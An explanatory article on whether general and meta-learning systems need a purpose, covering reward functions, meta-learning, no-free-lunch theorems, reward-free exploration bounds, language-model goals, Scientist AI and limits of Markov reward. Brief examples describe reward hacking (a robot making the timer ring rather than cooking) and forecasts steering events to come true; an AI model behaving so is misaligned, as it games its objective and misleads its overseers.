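# Does a general learning system need a purpose of its own, and how are goals given to systems that learn to learn?

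## What do "general learner", "meta-learner" and "purpose" mean here?

In machine learning, engineers build systems that improve with experience, instead of writing out every step of their behaviour by hand. Many of these systems learn a single task, such as playing Go or reading X-ray images. A *general learner* is a system whose learning method works across many kinds of task, with no one task fixed in advance. A *meta-learner* is a system that engineers have trained on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones quickly. Since either can serve many ends, there are questions about which end it will serve, who or what picks that end, and whether the end could ever belong to the system. The word "purpose" has several meanings in these questions, so people easily misunderstand one another.

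### Agent, reward and return

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook divides the world into an *agent*, which learns and decides, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each step the agent receives information about the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a *reward* and enters a new state.

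Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, even if it is inside the body of the robot or animal. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the component that computes its reward. Sutton and Barto place this component outside the agent because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change the reward at will.

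A *policy* is a rule that says what the system does in each situation, or after each history of situations. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each experience. The textbook's example is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards get their meaning from the order of preference they induce among policies, so a single reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every number in the can robot's reward function, for example, would not change which policies are best.

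The *return* is the total reward over a period, usually with later rewards counted for less. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy so as to raise the return it can expect:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and 𝔼 is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a can ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a can now, so the robot does better to take one can now than two cans ten steps later. With γ at 0.99, the two later cans are worth about 1.8 cans now, so the robot does better to wait. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a reward function alone does not determine which behaviour is best.

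### Learning to learn

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains learning to learn with the example of a robot chef. Every home has a different kitchen, so the robot has to learn each one after delivery. Learning from scratch there would take too long and could be dangerous, because a reinforcement learner acts more or less at random at first. The maker could instead train the robot in one kitchen and then adjust it in the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this method, known as transfer learning, as the limiting case of meta-learning in which there is only one training task.

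Suppose instead that the maker trains the robot in thousands of simulated kitchens. The robot learns how to get to know a kitchen by looking in the likely cupboards first, remembering what was there, and spending time on whatever is unusual. It can then find its way around the kitchen in a new home in minutes. Beck and colleagues call their robot chef an aspirational example, and the robotics work they surveyed dealt with narrower jobs such as handling objects and walking.

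Learning happens in two loops, one inside the other. The *inner loop* is the fast learning within one kitchen, which turns experience of that kitchen into a policy suited to it. The *outer loop* is the slow training across kitchens. It draws a kitchen from the *task distribution* (the training tasks and how often each occurs), runs the inner loop there, measures how well the resulting policies perform, and adjusts the inner loop to do better next time.

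Engineers assign different parts of a system to the inner and outer loops. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the outer loop sets the weights of a recurrent neural network, a network whose activity carries over from one step to the next. The inner loop runs in that activity and can keep learning after the weights are frozen. A kitchen robot of this type would hold the location of the spice shelf in the network's activity, without changing its parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a system in which the inner loop does change the parameters, while the outer loop tunes the settings of the learning algorithm. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, includes a system whose outer loop writes the reward functions for subgoals. People don't specify the subgoals in that system, but they still choose what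 the outer loop optimises.

A meta-learner need not be a very general learner. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares an agent trained in one maze, which learns the way through that maze, with an agent trained on a broad class of mazes, which learns a strategy for exploring new ones. The second agent is more general, but only across mazes. Beck and colleagues explain that meta-training fits the learning method to the training tasks, which speeds up learning on similar tasks but may weaken it on others. In their example, an agent has to find a goal at an unknown point on a circle. After meta-training, it adapts to a new goal within a handful of episodes, while an ordinary algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. The ordinary algorithm is slower but is not specialised to circles.

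People still shape systems that learn to learn. Beck and colleagues point out that human effort moves from designing the learning algorithm to designing the environments in which it develops. The maker of the kitchen robot no longer writes the method for searching a kitchen, but still picks the kitchens and the rewards.

### Five places where a purpose can sit

When someone asks what the kitchen robot is for, at least five answers are available.

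| Place | Meaning | In the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose | What the people who build or use the system want from it | Good dinners, made safely, in any customer's home |
| Training objective | The quantity that the training process adjusts the system to increase or decrease | Average return across the simulated kitchens |
| Reward signal | The numbers that arrive as the system acts | 1 for each finished dish |
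| Acquired goal | The goal that best explains what the trained system does, including in situations unlike its training | Whatever an observer infers from its conduct in new homes |
| Intrinsic purpose | A purpose that belongs to the system itself, which no designer or observer lends it | Disputed; possibly none |

The training objective differs from the designer's purpose when the designer rewards the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. The kitchen robot can have the same problem, because its training objective is built from rewards. Its objective can also differ from the maker's purpose because the average covers only the kitchens that the maker simulated. If none of them had a gas hob, the objective leaves out safety around gas hobs, however much customers care about it.

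Some gaps of this kind are deliberate. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the agent's reward as something the designer can optimise to meet the designer's own goals. They claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve performance. A designer may therefore get better results from an agent of limited ability by giving it a reward that differs from those goals.

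The training objective adds up rewards, but it differs from the reward signal when the maker allows free practice. Suppose the objective counts only the dinners that the robot cooks after its first three in each kitchen. The robot still receives rewards during the first three and can learn from them. Beck and colleagues note that such a period encourages riskier exploration. Someone who watched only the early rewards would think the robot was failing, when it could be doing very well by the training objective.

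The rewards a system earns in training may not be enough to tell which goal it has acquired. If the oven timer in every simulated kitchen rang at the moment a dish was finished, two robots could earn identical rewards throughout training even though one pursued finished dishes and the other pursued a ringing timer. In a home where a robot can turn the timer by hand, the first robot would cook, while the second would turn the dial to make the timer ring.

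An acquired goal is thus something an observer infers. Goertzel (2010), in *Goals and Meta-Goals*, distinguishes *implicit* goals, the quantities a system seems to an observer to be maximising, from *explicit* goals, which the system models itself as pursuing. He gives the example of his first company, where he thought he was giving equal weight to making money and building AI, but concluded in hindsight that his actions had favoured AI by about 70 to 30. He concedes that one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something, so the test is whether the description is simple and natural.

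Experiments can improve this inference. Abel and Ho describe an animal psychology method in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat already knows. Researchers take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old spot, and of a habit if it keeps going there. One could test the robot in the same way by moving the saucepans.

A robot that passed that test still might not have an intrinsic purpose. Goertzel allows that a system can pursue implicit goals without any concept of a goal. The robot might search for saucepans skilfully and flexibly even though everything it pursues comes from its maker's choice of kitchens and rewards. Philosophers disagree about what else the robot would need for the goal to be its own.

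### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Philosophers and engineers use the word "intrinsic" differently, and philosophers do not all use it alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists several phrases that philosophers use for intrinsic value, including the value a thing has "in itself" and "for its own sake". Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people often conflate two contrasts. The first is between things we value for their own sake (*final* goods) and things we value for what they lead to (*instrumental* goods). The second, in the wording that Langton (2007) quotes from her, concerns where the value comes from, whether from the thing itself or from some other source.

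Both contrasts also apply to goals, and they are independent of each other. The kitchen robot might pursue cooking as a final goal, but the goal would still be its maker's. A woman who saves money for a journey has an instrumental goal that is her own. An instrumental goal can also become a final one. Goertzel has known people who took a dull, well-paid job to fund another ambition and eventually came to treat the job as an end in itself. He calls this subgoal alienation. The change does not by itself determine whose goal it is.

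In engineering, an *intrinsic reward* is one that the learner computes for itself, for instance for novelty or progress in learning. A programmer might add a bonus of 0.1 each time the robot opens a cupboard it has not opened before. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual method, a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward and the task reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives much the same method. The robot computes the bonus, but the programmer wrote it and chose its weight, because a robot that explores will cook better. An intrinsic reward can therefore be lent to the system and serve its designer's ends.

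The term "intrinsic motivation" came from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. "Intrinsic" does not mean "internal" here, since all of an animal's reward signals, including those produced by food, arise inside the animal, as Singh and colleagues point out. Aubret and colleagues give the example of hunger, which comes from within but makes the animal eat to get something from the world, so the motivation is both internal and extrinsic. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) acknowledges that the word is misleading for this reason and suggests that "epistemic motivations" might have been a better term.

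Even within engineering, the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is unclear. Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function that would make a learning agent most successful across a range of environments, as scored by a separate fitness measure. In their two experiments, the best reward functions produced both intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. The researchers concluded that no computational feature sharply divides the two kinds of reward, which differ in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success.

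### The parts of the question

With these terms in hand, the question whether a general learner needs a purpose of its own comes apart into five:

1. Does learning need a goal at all, and if so, in which of the five places must the goal sit?
2. How do people specify a goal for a learner, and can they put every purpose into that form?
3. Does the trained system acquire the goal that its makers specified, or another that fitted the training equally well?
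4. Does intelligence bring any particular goal with it, so that a clever enough kitchen robot would give up cooking for something else?
5. Can a goal belong to a built system, or is it always on loan from a designer or an observer?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think the robot could not have learned anything without a training objective, and still think it has no purpose of its own, because its maker supplied the objective.

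## Can a system learn without being given a goal?

Any learning method needs a measure of whether one change to the system is better than another. In prediction, the usual measure is *prediction error*, the gap between what the system predicted and what then happened. Suppose the kitchen robot guesses what is in each cupboard before opening it, and its software adjusts its parameters after each wrong guess. The robot will learn about kitchens this way without needing to rank a cooked dinner above an empty table.

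Prediction error is a *criterion for learning* that scores the learner's output against data. A *goal about the world* ranks possible outcomes, and a system with such a goal acts to bring about the higher-ranked ones. The guessing robot has a criterion as its training objective, but it has no goal about the world as long as its guesses don't affect the cupboards. If it could also move the pans, the distinction would be less clear, because it could reduce its errors by putting the pans where it had predicted they would be.

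### No free lunch

A criterion alone is not enough for learning. Suppose three unlabelled jars each hold salt or sugar, and the robot has tasted the first two. One rule is to guess that the third jar matches the second, and another is to guess that it differs. There are eight ways to fill the jars, and each rule is right in four of them. If all eight are equally likely, the third jar is as likely to hold salt as sugar whatever the first two hold, so no rule does better than a coin toss.

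Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. If every possible problem is equally likely, all prediction methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) adds that the result requires some common conditions on the loss function, the rule that scores wrong predictions. To do better than chance, a learner needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in assumption about which patterns are more likely than others. The robot's first rule works well if cooks tend to keep jars of the same kind together.

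Even methods that look neutral contain such an assumption. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data held back from training. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* argues that the scientific community's preference for cross-validation must correspond to a bias towards some problems over others.

Real problems need not be like the eight equally likely jars. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for search problems, where the task is to find the input with the best value. All search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values among the inputs always produces another problem in the set. They argue that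 the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. Kitchens don't, for example, because a frying pan is more likely to be under the hob than in the fridge, and random shuffling would make the two equally likely.

The assumption can also be very broad. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias towards simplicity, which would let one algorithm succeed on all structured problems, meaning those whose data a shorter description can reproduce. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that every method that works from data alone must have a bias, but points out that many standard algorithms also take as input an explicit set of hypotheses that somebody has chosen. One can then justify the algorithm relative to that choice.

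So a learner needs a scoring rule, which the theorems assume when they compare average scores, and it needs assumptions about its tasks. Neither is a purpose. A purpose describes how someone wants the world to be, whereas an inductive bias is an assumption about how it is likely to be, so two cooks who disagree about how salty food should be can give their robots the same assumption about jars.

### Exploring before the goal arrives

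The robot with the jars learns from whatever data it gets. A robot that walks around a kitchen also has to choose what to look at, and it is harder to see how it could choose well without a goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies this case mathematically. The learner first explores an environment without any reward. It receives a reward function only after it has lost access to the environment, and must then compute a good policy for that reward from the data it has already collected.

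The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. At every step the reward lies between 0 and 1. The policy must have an expected return within a small margin ε of the best possible. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, set up a temporary reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that earn this reward, and so reach the state as often as possible.
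2. Pick policies at random from the resulting collection, run them, and record every transition.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition by counting. If pulling a drawer opened it in 80 of 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.8.
4. When a reward function arrives, compute a near-optimal policy for it from the estimated probabilities.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the learner can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues give the example of a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes. The algorithm can ignore such states because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's return. It collects enough data about the other states that, for any reward, every policy's expected return in the estimated model is close to its true value. The best policy in the model is therefore nearly the best in the environment. With high probability, this holds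 for any number of reward functions at once, even if an adversary designs them after seeing the data.

This readiness has a price. Jin and colleagues proved that any method with such a guarantee needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes of exploration, while a learner that knows its reward from the start needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning to pursue one known reward, where S is the number of states. In an environment with 100 states, it takes about 100 times as many.

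The extra factor arises because the learner has to find out more about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of 100 states with nearly equal probability. With one known reward, the learner only has to estimate the action's average payoff. If someone may later assign any payoffs to the states, it has to estimate the probability of reaching each one.

Later work improved the dependence on H but left the extra factor of S in place. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues needed H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, well above their lower bound. In 2021, Kaufmann and colleagues reduced the H⁵ to H⁴ and Ménard and colleagues reduced it to H³, according to Ridel and Cohen's *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026). For episodes of 20 steps, going from H⁵ to H³ divides the bound by 400. Ridel and Cohen proved that H³ is the best possible when the environment's rules may differ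 from one step to the next. Learning with a known reward takes H³SA/ε² episodes in that setting, so preparing for an arbitrary reward still takes S times as many. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 0.2, the formulas give 80 million episodes for a known reward and 8 billion for an arbitrary one, before constants and logarithmic factors.

### A limited list of possible goals

A kitchen robot might need to be ready for only a few hundred jobs, not every conceivable reward. Jin and colleagues left open whether a limited list of tasks would require less exploration, and *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed that it does. The paper's algorithm, UCBZero, attaches a bonus to each action in each state, and the bonus shrinks as the learner tries that action more often. The learner heads for the largest bonuses. Since the bonus depends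 only on the number of tries, the algorithm can run before any reward exists. Afterwards it goes back over the recorded episodes once for each of N tasks, with that task's rewards filled in.

UCBZero finds near-optimal policies for all N tasks after at most on the order of

$$\frac{(\log N+\iota)\,H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where ι is a logarithmic term that would be there even for a single task. Learning a thousand tasks separately would take a thousand times as many episodes as learning one. Here, log N for a thousand tasks is about 7. In the 100-state example ι is roughly 40, so the thousand tasks raise the total by about a sixth.

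For a single task, UCBZero has the same bound as the reward-guided algorithm that Zhang and colleagues adapted to create it. They suggest that pursuing reward while exploring may do little to speed up learning, and that it matters mainly when performance during learning counts.

The saving requires choosing the rewards without looking at the data. Someone who saw which parts of the kitchen the robot had explored least could invent a reward that depended on those parts. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the log N is unavoidable in their setting, where the learner sees only noisy samples of each reward and must estimate all N reward functions.

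*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removed the excess powers of H. The leading term of its bound is H³SA/ε², the same as for one known reward, and the bound holds for any number of fixed rewards up to some power of S, A and H. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rewards that the data must serve | Episodes of exploration, leading term | Relative cost with 100 states |
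|---|---|---|
| One, known from the start | H³SA/ε² | 1 |
| A limited list, fixed but unseen | H³SA/ε², if ε is small enough | About 1 |
| Any reward at all | H³S²A/ε² | 100 |

The bound of Li and colleagues has a second term that outweighs the leading one unless ε is tiny. In the example with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, ε must be below about two trillionths, by the formulas that Ridel and Cohen compare. Ridel and Cohen's own algorithm raises this threshold to about 0.0005. For larger ε, these guarantees do not establish that learning for an unseen list of rewards takes no more data than learning for one known reward.

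These bounds all apply to environments small enough for a table with one row per state. In larger environments, the number of episodes needed depends heavily on what the learner can assume. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) reports a proof that this number grows exponentially with H if the only assumption is that the best achievable return is a linear function of known features. For environments whose transitions have a certain linear structure, the paper's own lower bound is only on the order of H²d/ε², where d is the number of dimensions in that structure. As with the jars, the right assumption makes learning feasible and need not involve a goal.

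These explorers arguably do have goals. Jin and colleagues' algorithm uses thousands of temporary rewards, one for each state and step, and *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls its version an "exploration-driven reward function". But these rewards, like the curiosity rewards other researchers use, concern only what the learner has yet to find out, and they don't favour any use of the knowledge. Like the bonus for opening new cupboards, they still serve the designer's purpose. The results show that the learner can explore without being given the goal it will eventually serve.

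### Does a goal decide what to notice?

The exploration results apply to a learner that already has a list of states. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that in people and animals such a list depends on a goal. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the position of the crossing and the colour of the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The researchers take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects under one concept, such as "cup", because they serve the same purpose.

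One way to define a goal is as an order of preference over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A *telic state* is a class of distributions that are equally preferred under the goal. For someone who only cares about reaching the park, every route there belongs to the same telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café belong to a different telic state from those that don't.

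This suggests an argument against goal-free learning. A learner with limited memory and time cannot record every difference between situations, so it needs a goal to determine which differences matter. The exploration results partly support this argument. Before a robot can explore a kitchen by Jin and colleagues' method, someone has to decide what its states include, such as whether each cupboard is open but not the grain of the wood. If the later reward depends on the grain, the data will be useless.

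The bounds also show how much a goal can reduce the experience a robot needs. A kitchen with 20 cupboards, each open or closed, has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If the robot's job involves only 5 of the cupboards, and the robot knows this, it can work with 2⁵ = 32 states. If the number of actions and the rest of the formula stay the same, preparing for any reward in the full kitchen takes about 34 billion times as many episodes as learning the one job with 32 states.

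Other information besides a goal can also reduce how much the robot has to learn. If it can assume that opening one cupboard has no effect on the others, it can learn 20 small tables with two states each instead of one table with a million. If the maker has a rough idea of the likely jobs, they can also leave out details that none of those jobs involve.

Learning to predict can also determine some of what a system represents. Amir and colleagues describe how a physicist represents a pendulum by its angle and angular velocity, because these are enough to predict its motion once the forces are known. They think this choice reflects the physicist's own goals of prediction and control. That is true of the physicist, but a program scored only on prediction error could arrive at the same two quantities without any preference about how the pendulum swings.

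Amir and colleagues explicitly set aside how an agent acquires its model of the environment, and assume that the model stays fixed while the agent learns a policy. Their argument is therefore strongest as an account of how an agent with a task can represent its situation compactly. It does not show that a system needs a task to learn anything.

### Do language models have a goal?

A large language model begins as a network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. This is large-scale learning by a criterion, and researchers disagree about whether it involves a goal. Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, denied that it does in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and adopted the computer scientist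 John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton replied that prediction doesn't change the world, since it has no influence on the tokens that arrive.

Sutton also argued that without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing for a system to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so the learner can check its beliefs about what to do against what happens. A language model in conversation has no such check. Sutton says it can predict what a person would say but not what the world will do in response, and that it will not adjust itself when something unexpected happens.

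Patel gave his fuller answer in a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, where each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. More importantly, he argues, this training gives the model a starting point from which it can learn to pursue goals. Companies have used reinforcement learning to train models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications. Patel says the companies could not have done this without first training the models on human text.

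Patel's redescription is correct about the training objective, but it does not answer Sutton's point about the world. During training on a fixed text, the next token is the same whatever the model predicts. In a one-token episode, the model's prediction therefore earns a reward but cannot bring about a better or worse outcome in the world. Under the distinction between a criterion and a goal, Sutton is right that this stage of training specifies no goal about the world.

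The model may still have learned something, and it may still be intelligent. Sutton concludes that it isn't intelligent because of how he defines intelligence, and people who define intelligence by what a system can do will disagree. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that he doesn't use words in their usual sense. One commenter there accepts McCarthy's definition but notes that the goals need not be the intelligent system's own, since it is easy to imagine an intelligent servant.

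Sutton also gives learning without reward a large role. In the interview he describes an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a component that represents the current situation, and a model of what follows from each action. He says the agent learns the model by doing things and seeing what happens, and that the model is "not learned from reward." He considers reward a small but crucial part of what the model covers. Patel similarly observes that a reward for the final outcome carries only about one bit of information per episode, even if the episode is tens of thousands of tokens long, while animals learn far more from what they observe.

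Sutton and Patel differ less about goals once a company adds reinforcement learning. Sutton conceded in the interview that a model that solves mathematical problems can have the goal of finding the proof, and that its trainers in some way give it that goal. He doubted that this would carry over to the physical world, where a system has to learn from experience how things work. Patel thinks reinforcement learning turns the model into a coherent agent with goals. On either view, the model had already learned a great deal before anyone gave it a goal about the world.

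### A capable learner with no goals

Some researchers would prefer to leave the goal out permanently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without acting to change it. They fear that highly capable agents could pursue goals that nobody intended and escape human control. Scientist AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities, so that the system could report how uncertain it is.

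A Scientist AI would still have a training objective. Bengio and colleagues want one with a single best solution, the correct probability of each answer given the question and the data. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making it both safer and more accurate. They also intend the system to help scientists form hypotheses and choose experiments, assist in research on safer AI, and check the actions that other AI systems propose. But it should not acquire a goal about the world. The paper sets out a research plan and supports it with argument, and experiments would have to show whether a trained system turned out this way.

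However, goals may return once people act on the predictions. Suppose savers will withdraw their money from a bank only if a trusted forecast says that others are about to do so. A forecast of a bank run would then come true, and so would a forecast of calm. Since both would be accurate, something other than accuracy must determine which one is issued, and therefore what happens to the bank. If the developers scored the system on how its published forecasts turned out, training could favour forecasts that made the world easier to predict, much as the robot moves the pans to where it predicted they would be.

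Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using election forecasts as an example. They propose to keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world, and to ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. In the bank example, the only right answer to this question is calm. However, the remedy makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. If the system correctly says that a bridge would be jammed in its absence, drivers who read the forecast may take another road and prevent the jam.

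Such questions keep the system from steering events through its own forecasts, but others can still use its answers to do so. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is below a limit that people have set. This arrangement can only block actions that another system has proposed, but a small change would let it choose actions. A user could ask how likely each available action is to produce a desired outcome, and a simple program could carry out the action with the highest probability. This is close to the planning step of Jin and colleagues, in which a learner that has explored without a reward needs only a reward function to compute a policy. The predictor would be unchanged, but together with the program it would pursue the goal that the user supplied by choosing the outcome.

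## Can every purpose be written as a reward?

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume that a reward can express any purpose. Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan count it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

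*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why Sutton's hypothesis matters. If it is true, and if intelligence consists of achieving goals, as McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. If it is false, some purposes that designers have cannot be written as a reward, and nobody can give them to a reward-trained learner in the usual form.

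That usual form is a *Markov reward function*, which depends only on the current state, the action, and perhaps the next state. The can-collecting robot has this kind of reward, since it gets 1 for collecting a can whatever it did earlier in the day.

### Two meals that must differ

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who chooses a task and then looks for a reward that will get a learning agent to do it. The designer might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, for example, if those policies all tie for the highest expected return and every other policy gets less. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of definition, there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

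A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the kitchen robot cooks lunch and then dinner, and can make chicken (a) or fish (b) for each. The family likes both but won't eat the same thing twice in a day. The plans "a then b" and "b then a" are acceptable, while "a then a" and "b then b" are not. If r_L is the reward at lunch, r_D the reward at dinner and γ the discount factor, the four plans have these returns:

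$$V(ab)=r_L(a)+\gamma r_D(b)\qquad V(ba)=r_L(b)+\gamma r_D(a)$$

$$V(aa)=r_L(a)+\gamma r_D(a)\qquad V(bb)=r_L(b)+\gamma r_D(b)$$

The two acceptable plans contain the same four terms between them as the two unacceptable ones, so

$$V(ab)+V(ba)=V(aa)+V(bb).$$

If both acceptable plans had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can therefore rank both acceptable plans above both unacceptable ones. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the equation holds for every γ.

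The maker could settle for one acceptable plan. With no discounting, a reward of 1 for chicken at lunch and 1 for fish at dinner gives "a then b" a return of 2, and the robot will follow it. But this purpose is narrower than the family's. If the chicken is still frozen at noon, the robot has to cook fish for lunch, and it then earns more reward by cooking fish again for dinner.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies can have different scores. Suppose the family wants at least one vegetarian meal a day. A reward of 1 per vegetarian meal meets this standard because the three acceptable plans score 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable plan scores 0. But a robot that maximises this reward will cook two vegetarian meals every day, even though the family would be satisfied with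 one.

Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express in nearly every setting they tested. They treated each task as a set of acceptable policies and drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. In one of their simplest examples of a task that no Markov reward can express, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

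### Giving the reward a memory

The family's problem disappears if the reward can depend on what the robot cooked for lunch. The robot could earn 1 at dinner if the dish differs from the one at lunch, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable plans then earn 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0, before discounting. On the day of the frozen chicken, the robot cooks fish for lunch and chicken for dinner.

This reward is not Markov if the only states are "lunch" and "dinner". It becomes Markov if the designer splits "dinner" into "dinner after chicken" and "dinner after fish". Whether a purpose has a Markov reward therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state. The robot must also be able to observe the added information, or the reward for cooking chicken at dinner will seem to switch between 1 and 0 from day to day for no reason.

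Adding memory to the state can greatly increase the number of states. A rule about the last ten meals, with two possible dishes at each, needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the state. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason they focus on Markov rewards.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the same two-state problem without memory by using two rewards, each with a minimum total. The two states alternate forever, and γ is 0.9. In the kitchen example, each fish meal earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The minimum discounted totals are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of fish meals must be between 2 and 8. That number is 10 if the robot always cooks fish, 0 if it never does, and about 4.7 or 5.3 if it cooks fish once a day, so only the two acceptable plans qualify.

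But a robot that tossed a coin before every meal would also qualify. Its discounted number of fish meals would average 5, even though it would serve the same dish twice on half of all days. Miura's guarantee covers only policies that involve no chance. By Miura's more general condition, no set of minimums could admit both acceptable plans and exclude the coin-tosser, because its average use of each dish at each meal is an exact mix of theirs. Under the reward with a memory, however, the coin-tosser earns only half as much as the acceptable plans.

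### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which purposes can be written as a Markov reward. They define a purpose as a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preference may be the agent's or the designer's. If it is the designer's, the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may include things the agent can't see, such as whether the guests enjoyed their dinner.

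They proved that a Markov reward exists for such a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The discount factor may vary from one experience to another. The first four conditions come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

*Completeness* means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare two options does not meet this condition, because being unable to compare them is different from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between an apple and a banana, you should prefer the apple once a penny is added to it. But a judge who cannot rank a just sentence against a merciful one may still be unable to rank them after a small improvement to one. A reward would have to give each sentence a number, which would either rank one above the other or make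 them equal.

*Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers curry to soup and soup to pizza also prefers curry to pizza. One diner's preferences will usually meet this requirement, but a family's votes might not. Suppose Ann ranks the dishes, from best to worst, curry, soup, pizza; Ben ranks them soup, pizza, curry; and Cal ranks them pizza, curry, soup. Two of the three prefer curry to soup, two prefer soup to pizza, and two prefer pizza to curry. If the robot's purpose is to give the majority what it prefers, no assignment of numbers to dishes can represent that purpose.

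*Independence* means that your preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

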